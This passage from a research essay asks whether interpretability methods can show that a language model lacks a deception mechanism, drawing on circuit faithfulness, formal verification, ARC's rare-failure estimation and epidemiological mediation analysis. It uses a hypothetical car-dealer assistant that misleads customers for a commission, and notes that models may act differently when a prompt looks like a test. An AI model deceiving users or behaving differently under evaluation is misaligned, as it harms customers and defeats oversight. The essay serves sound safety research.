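The researchers next searched for omitted heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's errors. They added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the prompt, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 separate prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Pushing every answer towards the wrong name reproduced only 20.4%, so the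 restored heads must carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

Some of that information is about the object being given. For each of the 137 newly reproduced errors, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads had read from the object's position with what they would have read from the word "snack". The circuit then chose the correct name on 107 of them. An analyst who trusted the 26-head circuit could have claimed that GPT-2 has no mechanism by which the object affects the choice of name. A faithfulness score of 0.956 would have supported that claim, even though the claim would have been false on about 0.4% of prompts.

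This is good evidence that a high average can hide a real mechanism. But the researchers knew the right answers, so they could separate the errors and look for what caused them. A team looking for deception may not know which of the model's statements are lies. Zhang and colleagues recommend error reproduction as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

### Proofs that cover a region of inputs

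Tests can only cover a finite number of inputs, while a proof can cover infinitely many. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that satisfy

|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a region.

The region might be all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph. The researchers feed the same input to the full network and a copy of the circuit, and give the combined network to a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. Starting with the whole network as the circuit, they try removing one component at a time, and keep each removal only if the verifier can still prove that the two outputs differ by at most δ throughout the region. Inside the region, then, nothing left out of the final circuit can make the model's output differ from the circuit's by more than δ, no matter how rarely it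 acts.

They compared these circuits with ones found by the same procedure using sampled inputs instead of proofs. All of the proven circuits stayed within the bound throughout the region, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of the sampled ones did, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Finding a proven circuit took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for a sampled one.

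A second guarantee covers the choice of ablation. The verifier accounts for every value the removed parts could take over a region of inputs, rather than setting them to zero or an average. This would prevent a team from improving its score by choosing a convenient baseline.

The networks in these experiments are small image classifiers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. The regions are also small, each covering only slight changes to a known image. A buyer mentioning a mechanic changes a conversation by more than that, so a proof of this kind would have to cover a much larger region to exclude the assistant's lie.

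Unexplained residuals are one reason such proofs are hard to extend. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved minimum accuracies for small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. A more faithful understanding of the model led to tighter bounds, and the main obstacle was that errors with no known structure accumulated. Suppose 1,000 small errors could each shift the output by up to 0.001. If their signs were random, they would typically add up to about 0.03. Without an explanation that rules out the worst case, a proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same direction, for a total shift of 1.

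In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply verification to language models one layer at a time. They replace words in a sentence with synonyms, draw a region around the resulting activations, and calculate an upper bound on the error an SAE or transcoder could make in that region. For GPT-2's SAEs, the bound grew in later layers. The largest errors they actually found also grew, so loose proofs can't be the only cause. Training the layer 6 SAE to keep the bound small reduced the bound by about 90%.

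Synonyms can also change what an auditor would read from the features. In one example, a small rewording changed the most active features for a request from ones about cultivating a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. Even with the improved training, the researchers could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20. Some of this instability may come from the model itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

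Ladner and Althoff cannot yet link the layers into a guarantee for the whole model. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region they can handle is about five times too small. They also note that even an SAE with a small worst-case error might have too few features to represent an unsafe feature.

### Circuits certified to be stable

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee that is easier to scale. Circuit discovery starts from a set of examples, and small changes to that set can produce a different circuit. To prevent this, they run an existing discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that it selects consistently. They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing up to a stated number of examples would not change the decision about any certified component. The limit is one example in their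 main image experiments and up to 59 in others. This takes only about 2.4 times as long as running the discovery method once, and it works on GPT-2 small.

This guarantee protects against a circuit that depends on a lucky choice of examples. It does not cover new inputs, and it could make a rare mechanism harder to find. Suppose a component matters for only one example in the set, and each random subset leaves out 60% of the examples, as in the main image experiments. That example would appear in only 40% of the subsets, so the discovery method would select the component too rarely to certify it, and the final circuit would omit it.

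Anani and colleagues tested circuits for individual object classes on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs. The full model classified 7% of the photographs correctly, and the certified circuits classified 94% correctly. That is a good result for isolating how a network recognises a crocodile. But because these circuits succeed on many images where the model fails, they cannot explain those failures, just as the 26-head circuit could not explain most of GPT-2's failures.

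### Estimating rare failures from a model's structure

The methods so far compare a model with a simplified version of it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to calculate the probability of a catastrophic output directly from the model's weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. This estimate needs about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

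The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden trigger caused all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) argues that deception can arise from how components interact even when each is harmless alone, so researchers need to divide a model into pieces that are simple and cannot coordinate.

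ARC calls the right kind of estimate "mechanistic". It has no formal definition of the term, but the main idea is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what has been seen. Suppose someone checks 100 of a model's 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the model outputs 1 on all of them. Ordinary sampling would estimate its average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern and a default estimate of 0 would give 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 checked outputs and leaves the rest at the default.

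An early test by Wu and Hilton, who tried several methods on small transformer language models, did not favour this approach. According to *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, the best method was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for oversampling them.

ARC has since had more success with simpler networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied MLPs with random weights. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. At each layer they track the average activations, how the activations vary together, and some of the ways their distribution departs from a bell curve.

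One experiment estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much compute as running 5,695 samples. If none of those samples crossed the threshold, the 3/n rule would show only that the probability was below about 1 in 1,900. The experiment's method had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000.

These networks had not been trained. Training can create specific dependencies that the method does not track, and a hidden mechanism would consist of such dependencies. ARC hopes to follow a model throughout training and record this structure as it develops. Wu and colleagues expect that applying the method to trained networks will require access to the training history, or to whatever process selected the weights. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model might therefore be unable to use the method.

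*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that training frontier models this way is a long way off. Progress on trained networks has been on a much smaller scale. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Of the three models ARC discusses in detail, it fully understands the smallest but not the largest.

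If ARC succeeds, its evidence would also differ in kind from the evidence for the absence claims discussed so far. ARC expects that its explanations may be as large as the network itself and incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use an explanation to calculate the probability of a catastrophic output, so nobody would need to read the features. The estimate would still depend on a reliable detector for such outputs and on a stated distribution of inputs. ARC's proposed training scheme partly addresses the dependence on the input distribution by searching for distributions on which catastrophes are more likely.

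### Whether safety requires a worst-case guarantee

None of these methods can currently support a claim that a frontier model lacks a mechanism. If the standard were worst-case proof, no one could make such a claim, and developers would still have to decide whether to release their models.

Other safety fields do not demand this kind of proof. Drug regulators approve medicines after trials on a few thousand patients. If no one in a trial of 3,000 people has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to one patient in a thousand by the 3/n rule. Regulators accept that risk and keep collecting reports after approval. Aircraft designers must show that they expect a catastrophic failure less than about once in a billion flight hours. They cannot test for that long, so they combine the measured failure rates of individual parts with an analysis of which failures are independent. This resembles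 ARC's example, except that engineers designed the aircraft and know much more about how its parts interact.

Statistical methods for language models are also improving. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate how often a given query leads to a harmful answer. *Predicting rare LLM failures* measures failures in modified versions of a model, where they are common, and extrapolates to the original. According to the paper, the relationship used for the extrapolation may not hold in other settings.

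This reply is convincing for failures that occur roughly at random. It is weaker for deception, because a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, whereas a drug's side effects do not depend on whether the patient is in a trial. People can also deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Sampling from real conversations instead of test prompts would reduce the first problem. Three million clean samples would then put an upper bound on how often the mechanism acts in actual use, as long as people keep using the model the same way.

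## How epidemiologists report effects that measured pathways leave unexplained

Epidemiologists rarely explain all of an effect, and most don't expect to. They measure the pathways they can, estimate how much of the effect runs through them, and publish the remainder along with the assumptions behind the estimate. Some researchers want interpretability to adopt the same practice. They would treat a residual of 20% as an ordinary finding, which neither supports nor refutes a claim that a model lacks a mechanism. Readers can judge the residual only if they know how the team measured it and what the team assumed.

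"Direct effect" is an unfortunate name for this remainder, because it means only the effect that doesn't go through the mediators researchers measured. If smoking raises the risk of a heart attack by 10 percentage points, and 4 of those go through blood pressure, the other 6 are the direct effect, even if they all go through blood clotting and damaged arteries. A researcher who also measured clotting would move some of the 6 into the indirect effect, although nothing about smoking would have changed.

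The traditional way to estimate direct and indirect effects uses two regressions. *Mediation Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2016) calls this the difference method. The first regression predicts the outcome from the exposure and some background variables. The second adds the mediator. If the coefficient on the exposure falls from 10 to 6, the direct effect is 6 and the indirect effect is 4.

These numbers have a causal meaning only under strong assumptions. Researchers must have adjusted for every common cause of the exposure and outcome, the exposure and mediator, and the mediator and outcome. The exposure must also not affect any of the common causes of the mediator and outcome. VanderWeele uses a randomised trial of therapy for depression to show what can go wrong. Patients who received therapy had fewer symptoms three months later, but they also used more antidepressants, which might have explained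 the benefit. In a simple regression, antidepressants appeared to make depression worse, and the direct effect of therapy appeared larger than its total effect. This was almost certainly because the patients who took antidepressants were in more difficult circumstances.

A team studying a language model chooses the prompt and sets the features itself, so common causes cannot mislead it in this way. But like epidemiologists, it may measure a variable that is a poor stand-in for the pathway it has in mind. Two well-known studies show how much this can matter.

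### Whitehall II and the effect of measuring again

In Britain, as in most countries, people in lower-ranking jobs die younger. Stringhini, Sabia and colleagues (2010), in *Association of Socioeconomic Position With Health Behaviors and Mortality*, asked how much of this gap smoking, alcohol, diet and physical activity explain. They used Whitehall II, which has followed London civil servants since 1985. Of the 9,590 people in their analysis, 654 died by April 2009. The risk of death was 1.60 times as high in the lowest grades as in the highest.

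They calculated the explained share as

share = (β without behaviours − β with behaviours) / β without behaviours,

where β is the logarithm of the risk ratio between the lowest and highest grades. When they adjusted for behaviours measured repeatedly over the years, the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.14. The logarithms are 0.47 and 0.13, so the share is 0.34/0.47, or 72%. When they used only the answers that people gave at the start of the study, the share was 42%.

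| Behaviour | Share explained, measured once | Share explained, measured up to four times |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 32% | 35% |
| Diet | 7% | 17% |
| Physical activity | 5% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 3% | 12% |
| All four together | 42% | 72% |

The unexplained part fell from 58% to 28% without anyone proposing a new pathway. People's habits had changed over two decades, and a single questionnaire in the 1980s could not record those changes. For example, an unhealthy diet was 2.6 times as common in the lowest grades as in the highest at the start, and 5.2 times as common by the end.

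Repeated measurement can also inflate the explained share, so 72% is not necessarily more accurate than 42%. Someone who is already seriously ill may stop exercising, and the analysis would then attribute the death to inactivity. Stringhini and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate such cases from deaths that inactivity caused. They also note that a formula common in earlier studies, which uses the excess risk instead of its logarithm, would have given 77%. The 95% confidence interval around the 72% runs from 42% to 154%, whereas most earlier studies had published the percentage without an interval.

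The share also depends on who is in the study. A year later, the same group compared Whitehall II with GAZEL, a study of employees at the French national gas and electricity company (Stringhini, Dugravot and colleagues, 2011, *Health Behaviours, Socioeconomic Status, and Mortality*). The four behaviours explained 75% of the gap in London and only 19% in France. They were about equally dangerous in both places, but explained less in France because they varied much less with rank there. At the start, smoking was 19 percentage points more common in the lowest grades than in the highest in London, but only 5 points more common in France.

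The same thing could happen in a model. A feature might have the same influence on the output in two sets of prompts, yet carry 75% of an effect in one and 19% in the other, because the change from a′ to a barely activates it in the second. A team that measured the explained share on conversations about used cars could not assume the same share for conversations about mortgages.

### Smoking, lung cancer and a region of chromosome 15

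People with certain genetic variants in a region called 15q25.1 are more likely to get lung cancer. They also tend to smoke more, and the region contains genes for the receptors that nicotine acts on. The variants might cause cancer by making people smoke more, or they could act in some other way.

In *Genetic variants on 15q25.1, smoking, and lung cancer*, VanderWeele, Asomaning and colleagues (2012) combined a study at Massachusetts General Hospital with three others to estimate the direct effects of two variants on lung cancer and their indirect effects through the amount people smoked. For the first variant, the direct effect multiplied the odds of lung cancer by 1.26, while the indirect effect multiplied them by only 1.01. The amount people smoked accounted for 3.2% of the increased risk from the first variant and 2.3% from the second. Allowing for a great deal of error in the smoking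 data raised these shares only to 12.5% and 9.2%. They concluded that the variants act mainly through other pathways.

The 97% direct effect may reflect how smoking was measured, rather than harm that the variants do to the lungs by themselves. Munafò, Timofeeva and colleagues (2012), in *Association Between Genetic Variants on Chromosome 15q25 Locus and Objective Measures*, suspected that the problem lay in asking people how much they smoke. They looked instead at cotinine, a substance that the body makes from nicotine and that a blood test can detect.

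Among 2,932 current smokers, each copy of the risk variant was associated with one extra cigarette a day and an extra 139 nanomoles of cotinine per litre of blood. Comparing people who reported smoking the same number of cigarettes reduced the cotinine difference by only 18%, so reported smoking left most of it unexplained. Carriers seem to take in more nicotine from each cigarette, perhaps by inhaling more deeply, or else they underreport how many they smoke.

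Munafò and colleagues then calculated how much the extra cotinine would be expected to raise the odds of cancer. An earlier study implied that each additional nanomole per litre raises the log odds by 0.001945. Multiplying this by the extra 138.72 nanomoles per litre gives 0.27, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.31. The published odds ratio for the variant was 1.32, so they concluded that the variant's effect runs "largely, if not wholly" through exposure to tobacco.

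That match is impressive, but it comes from combining separate studies, and one blood test is a limited measure of lifetime smoking. Margaret Spitz, a co-author of the study by VanderWeele and colleagues, wrote in an editorial that the new results favoured mediation by smoking but left its degree undetermined, according to ecancer's *Genetic variants tobacco exposure and lung cancer risk*. Other estimates do not settle the question. In *Role of Nicotine Dependence*, nicotine dependence mediated about 15% of the association with one type of lung cancer. Wang, Broderick and colleagues (2011), in *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk*, argued that even one extra cigarette a day was enough to explain the risk.

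The 3% and the "largely, if not wholly" can both be correct, because they refer to different mediators. If carriers inhale more deeply, that part of the effect doesn't depend on the number of cigarettes they smoke. Deeper inhalation would also make each cigarette more harmful to carriers, which fits the interaction between the variants and smoking that VanderWeele and colleagues found. It would be a mistake to treat the 97% as evidence of a pathway unrelated to smoking.

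Interpretability researchers could make that mistake in either direction. Suppose the commission affects the car dealer's assistant through a concept like "this sale benefits my employer", and the feature with that label tracks the concept only loosely. Holding the feature fixed would leave most of the effect in place. Researchers might then suspect a hidden mechanism when they have only measured a known one poorly. They might also attribute the whole residual to poor measurement without running a check like the cotinine test.

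### When the proportion mediated misleads

Both studies report a percentage, which is unreliable when its denominator is uncertain. In Whitehall II, for example, Stringhini and colleagues found that behaviours explained 94% of the gap between grades in deaths from causes other than cancer and cardiovascular disease, with a confidence interval from 35% to 595%. The risk ratio for the gap was 1.67, but its confidence interval started at 1.01, which would mean almost no gap. They calculated the interval for the share by repeating the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the participants. In some resamples the gap must have nearly vanished, and dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous percentage.

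For cancer, the gap was so small that the researchers did not calculate a share. The risk ratio was 1.07, with 1 well inside its confidence interval. They still did not conclude that rank has no effect on cancer. Some cancers are more common among poorer people and others among richer people, so opposite gradients could have cancelled out.

Opposing pathways can also cancel out within a single outcome. Suppose the promise of a commission raises the assistant's preference for "no accident" by 5 points through features the team has read. It also lowers the preference by 4.9 points through parts nobody has read, perhaps because the model learned to be careful when money is involved. The total effect is 0.1, so the proportion mediated is 5/0.1, or 5,000%, which makes no sense as a proportion. A team that looked only at the total would conclude that the commission makes almost no difference. If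 a later round of training weakened the unread part, the assistant would start to mislead customers.

Lecture slides from Queen's University (2024) advise students never to use the proportion mediated on its own as evidence for or against mediation. Reporting the effects in their original units is a simple remedy. For example, "plus 5 through the features we read, minus 4.9 through everything else" makes sense whatever the total is.

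When a team claims that a model lacks a mechanism, the total effect is usually zero. For example, a team usually claims that a model has no mechanism for deception when it has never seen the model deceive anyone. If the outcome is whether the assistant lies, and it never lies on any prompt the team tries, then Y(a) and Y(a′) are both zero for every pair. The proportion mediated is then 0/0, which is undefined. A team that reports "95% explained" in support of such a claim must therefore have explained something else, probably the model's honest answers.

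A continuous score solves part of this problem. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds of "no accident", and the commission raises it from −12 to −9. The assistant still tells the truth nearly every time, since the probability of the false answer rises only from about 6 to about 120 in a million. But the score now shows a total effect of 3, which can be divided up. However, whatever moves the score from −12 to −9 may not be what would move it past zero. A mechanism that switches on only under particular conditions would contribute nothing to the 3.

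The team could also instruct or train the model to lie. The team would then have a real effect to divide among pathways, though the resulting shares would describe the mechanism it had induced.

### How medicine set a required share, and what happened in CAST

Statisticians have proposed a minimum explained share in one area of medicine, the use of surrogate endpoints in drug trials. A surrogate endpoint is a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome researchers care about, as blood pressure can for strokes. Researchers want to use surrogates because trials often take years to show whether a treatment prevents deaths. But a drug might improve the surrogate and still harm patients in some other way.

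In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should give them no further information about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

In mediation terms, the treatment's whole effect has to pass through the surrogate, leaving a direct effect of zero. No trial can prove this, because a trial that finds no remaining effect may have been too small to detect one.

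In 1992, Laurence Freedman and colleagues therefore suggested estimating the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains, with essentially the same formula that Stringhini and colleagues later used. They would accept a surrogate if the lower confidence limit exceeded a threshold such as 50% or 75%. This test is demanding. The behaviours in Whitehall II explained 72% of the gap, but they would fail even at the 50% threshold because the lower limit was 42%.

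This rule is the closest precedent for deciding how much of a model's behaviour must run through identified parts to support a claim that a mechanism is absent. A safety team could adopt it almost unchanged by requiring the lower limit for the share carried by features it has interpreted to be above 75%, but the history of surrogate endpoints suggests that this would not be enough.

In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats seemed certain to help. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by comparing two drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It randomised only patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment, so the drugs were known to improve the surrogate outcome, extra heartbeats, in these patients. After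 an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

That is about 48 additional deaths for every 1,000 patients. Nobody knows how many lives the suppression of extra beats saved, if any. If it saved 10 per 1,000, the drugs must have caused 58 deaths per 1,000 by other routes, and the proportion explained by the surrogate would be negative. Suppressing extra beats could therefore have saved lives, as doctors believed, even though the drugs increased deaths overall.

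Freedman's rule would have shown that this surrogate was unreliable, but only after researchers had counted the deaths in a trial. To calculate the proportion explained, researchers need data on the real outcome, and once they have those data, they no longer need a surrogate for that drug. They hope to use the surrogate for the next drug, which may have side effects that the first did not. Statisticians therefore later put more weight on combining many trials to see whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate reliably predicts its effect on the outcome.

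A claim that a model lacks a mechanism for deception treats inactive deception features as a surrogate for honesty. If a developer trains a model until those features stop activating, the surrogate has improved, but the model may still deceive people through another mechanism. The lying game described earlier shows that this is a realistic worry. The equivalent of combining many trials would be to check whether inactive features go with honest answers across many models and behaviours where the truth is known.

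### A reporting guideline and what researchers do without one

If no threshold is safe, researchers should at least report exactly what they did. *A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses of Randomized Trials and Observational Studies* (Lee, Cashin and colleagues, 2021) lists what such a report should include. A panel of 19 experts rated possible items over three rounds, and a smaller group settled the final list. The guideline, called AGReMA, has 25 items for studies that focus on mediation and a short form with 9 items for studies where mediation is a secondary question.

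The AGReMA items that matter here call for researchers to draw their causal model, state their assumptions, say how and when they measured the mediator, and report any sensitivity analysis. A sensitivity analysis calculates how far a conclusion would move if an assumption failed by a stated amount. AGReMA calls for an estimate of the causal effect only if the researchers think their assumptions make one feasible, so they can follow the guideline without reporting what share of the effect the mediator explains.

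*A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* (Rizzo, Cashin and Bagg, 2022) covers a random sample of 50 mediation studies. Researchers stated the assumptions behind the analysis in only 5 studies (10%) and tested how much unmeasured common causes could change the result in 7 (14%). In 32 studies, they collected all their data at a single point in time, which makes it hard to know whether the mediator came before the outcome.

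Researchers who use formal causal methods do better on some points. Liu, Ulbricht and colleagues (2016) reviewed 13 such studies in *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*. Most of the studies dealt with unmeasured common causes in some way, but most also gave too little detail about whether their assumptions held. The majority did not consider error in measuring the mediator, the problem that Munafò and colleagues found in the research on chromosome 15.

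The studies in both reviews appeared before AGReMA, so these numbers show why epidemiologists wanted a guideline but not whether it has helped. They suggest that interpretability researchers should not expect good reporting to develop by itself. Epidemiologists had precise definitions of direct and indirect effects from 1992, yet about 25 years later most studies in the larger review still left out the assumptions.

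### The proposal that interpretability papers disclose their assumptions

Lin and Liu's *Position* (May 2026) proposes a similar norm for mechanistic interpretability. It concerns identification, which means establishing that the evidence and stated assumptions are enough to determine a causal effect. Under this norm, researchers would state in every paper's abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. They would then list their assumptions in a numbered section of the main text. They would test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or at least say what finding would count against it. Finally, they would discuss what would remain of the claim if the key assumptions failed.

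Lin and Liu mainly object that researchers report a good score on a metric such as faithfulness as if it settled the causal question. For the GPT-2 circuit that names who receives an object, they would have had the researchers state three assumptions that a high faithfulness score does not establish: that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate parallel circuits that are normally inactive, and that the chosen score captures the behaviour.

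Two of Lin and Liu's other examples show how researchers could wrongly conclude that a model lacks a concept. Removing a concept from a few neurons may change nothing because the model spreads the concept over many neurons. Lin and Liu also cite a comparison of SAEs of different sizes, in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. A team that used the smaller SAE to search for a deception feature could miss one that the larger SAE contains.

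An audit of ten prominent papers suggests that disclosure is rare. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a metric as causal support without distinguishing between the two, and three more did so in part. The other two, which made the distinction clearly, were about how such metrics fail.

This is useful evidence about ten papers that Lin and Liu chose themselves and that one person coded. Their second audit, of 30 papers, adds less than it seems to. It also found no dedicated sections, but the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. Abstracts almost never mention such sections, so the count would probably have been zero whether or not the papers had them. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).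 Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as substituting a metric for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

The audits also don't show that interpretability is behind epidemiology in reporting assumptions, because they used different standards. Rizzo and colleagues counted any study that reported its assumptions, while Lin and Liu looked for a dedicated section. By Rizzo and colleagues' looser standard, six of Lin and Liu's ten papers might have passed at least in part, compared with 10% of the epidemiological studies.

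One of the three objections Lin and Liu answer is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that the norm applies only to papers that use causal language, and that other researchers can describe their results without it. This leaves a loophole for claims of absence, such as "We found no deception features." That sentence contains no causal language, but a developer who cites it as a reason to release a model is relying on a causal claim.

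Another objection is that the field is too young for formal requirements. They reply that they do not impose any particular causal framework and only ask researchers to write down what their methods already assume. This seems right, and writing down those assumptions takes little effort. The third objection is that the new sections would turn into boilerplate, which they hope to prevent with templates and guidance for reviewers. This is the most serious of the three, and nothing in the epidemiological reviews shows that a checklist would prevent it.

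Lin and Liu also do not discuss the objection that economists and epidemiologists worry about identification because they usually cannot carry out the intervention they are interested in, whereas interpretability researchers can. Several of the assumptions Lin and Liu list, such as that each feature stands for a single concept, are about what the measurement means, and an epidemiologist would probably classify them as measurement error. This is a reason to rename the new section but not to omit it, since measurement error made cigarettes per day such a misleading mediator.

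For the car dealer's assistant, a report in this style would divide the commission's 10 points from the first example into 5 that went through features the team had read, 3 that went through unread features, and 2 that bypassed the features entirely. It would also name the prompts and state the assumption that features labelled "reassuring tone" do nothing else. To test that assumption, the team could switch those features on in unrelated conversations and see whether the model became less truthful. If it did, some of the 5 points would no longer count as explained, and the team should report how many.

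## Sensitivity bounds, and what they can bound inside a network

A sensitivity analysis shows how much a conclusion depends on an assumption, which stating the assumption alone does not. Readers can then judge whether the assumption could plausibly fail by enough to change the conclusion. In mediation analysis, most of these methods deal with unmeasured confounders, here meaning common causes of the mediator and the outcome.

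### Why randomising the exposure is not enough

In the depression trial described earlier, chance decided who received therapy, so patients in difficult circumstances should have been about equally common in both groups. But the patients and their doctors decided who took antidepressants. Suppose that half of each group is in difficult circumstances, and that patients take antidepressants at these invented rates:

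| Group | Rate in difficult circumstances | Rate among other patients | Share of takers in difficult circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| No therapy | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Therapy | 90% | 80% | 53% |

To estimate the direct effect of therapy, researchers compare patients with the same value of the mediator, such as those who take antidepressants. Among these patients, the group without therapy contains more people in difficult circumstances, which makes therapy look better than it is. Statisticians call this collider bias. Randomisation doesn't prevent it, because it balanced the two groups as a whole but not the antidepressant takers within them.

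*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) uses the name "sequential ignorability" for the assumption that rules this out. The exposure must be as good as random among people with the same background variables, and the mediator must be as good as random among those who also have the same exposure. Randomising the exposure guarantees only the first condition, and the data cannot show whether the second holds.

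In their example, 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public order version were 0.54 points less tolerant of the Klan on a seven-point scale, although the confidence interval included zero. An estimated 0.51 points of this difference came from the report's effect on how important students thought public order was. The experimenters randomised the reports but only measured the importance students placed on public order. Conservative students might have cared more about public order and also been more sympathetic to the Klan, which would distort the 0.51 estimate.

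*Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding in causal mediation analysis* (Lindmark, 2021) explains that sequential ignorability also rules out common causes that the exposure affects. If therapy improved patients' sleep, and sleep affected both their use of antidepressants and their depression, the assumption would fail even if the researchers had measured sleep perfectly.

### Bounding the direct effect with two parameters

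Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, limit the damage that a confounder U can do without assuming anything about what U is or how it is distributed. They express effects as risk ratios, so a direct effect of 1.8 means that the exposure multiplies the risk by 1.8 without changing the mediator. The analyst chooses two numbers:

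- **RR1** measures how strongly U predicts the outcome. Among exposed people with the same mediator value, divide the highest risk at any value of U by the lowest. RR1 is the largest such ratio for any mediator value.
- **RR2** measures how unevenly U is distributed. Among people with the same mediator value, divide the share of exposed people who have a given value of U by the share of unexposed people who have it. RR2 is the largest such ratio for any values of U and the mediator.

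In the antidepressant example, patients in easier circumstances make up 47% of the takers with therapy and 33% of the takers without it. The ratio of these shares, 1.41, is the largest in the example, so it is the value of RR2.

The two numbers combine into a bounding factor:

BF = RR1 × RR2 / (RR1 + RR2 − 1), and true direct effect ≥ observed direct effect / BF.

The formula comes from comparing two averages. To estimate the direct effect, researchers need the average risk that exposed people would have if U were distributed as it is among unexposed people with the same mediator value. Without data on U, they get the average under U's distribution among the exposed instead.

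Scale the risks so that the lowest is 1 and the highest is RR1. Any average of them can then be written as 1 + (RR1 − 1)w, with w between 0 and 1. Let w₁ be the value of w for the exposed distribution of U and w₀ the value for the unexposed one. No value of U is more than RR2 times as common among the exposed, so w₁ is at most RR2 × w₀. The observed effect is therefore too large by a factor of at most

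[1 + (RR1 − 1)w₁] / [1 + (RR1 − 1)w₁/RR2].

This fraction grows with w₁. At its maximum, where w₁ = 1, it equals BF.

Suppose the observed direct effect is 1.8 and both parameters are 2. Then BF is 4/3, or about 1.33, and the true direct effect is at least 1.8/1.33 = 1.35. In the worst case, every exposed person and half of the unexposed have the high-risk value of U. The two average risks are then 2 and 1.5, which differ by a factor of 1.33.

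To explain the effect away entirely, BF would have to reach 1.8. If both parameters equal δ, this means δ²/(2δ − 1) = 1.8, and so

δ = 1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8) = 3.0.

Epidemiologists call this number the mediational E-value. Confounding cannot account for the whole observed effect if both parameters are below 3.0. BF also never exceeds the smaller parameter, so if either is below 1.8, no value of the other is enough.

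*The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older workers in Germany, reports E-values for indirect effects of 1.92 for women and 3.06 for men, and calls its E-values relatively high. But no fixed scale separates high E-values from low ones. An E-value of 1.92 is reassuring only if the researchers have already adjusted for every confounder likely to be that strong.

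Ding and VanderWeele apply their method to the study of chromosome 15 and lung cancer. The direct effect was 1.72 (confidence interval 1.34 to 2.21) for people with two copies of a variant compared with people who have none. The E-value is 2.83 for the estimate and 2.02 for the lower limit, which they consider fairly substantial confounding. But the blood tests described in the previous section suggest that most of this "direct" effect runs through tobacco. The E-value could not reveal this because it addresses confounders, not a poorly measured mediator.

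### How large an effect a null result could hide

Researchers use these calculations to check whether an effect they have found could really be zero. A team making an absence claim has instead found little or no effect outside its features, and needs to know how large the true effect could be.

Ding and VanderWeele give only a lower limit for the direct effect. Sjölander and Waernbaum (2024), in *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding*, add an upper one. In its simplest form,

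true direct effect ≤ observed direct effect × BF,

where RR2 now measures how much more common a value of U is among the *unexposed*. If the observed direct effect is 1.0, meaning no effect, and both parameters are 2, the true effect could be as large as 1.33. If both are 3, it could be 1.8.

An E-value for a null result therefore requires the team to decide first how large an effect would matter. If the smallest such effect is T, hiding it takes parameters of T + √(T(T − 1)):

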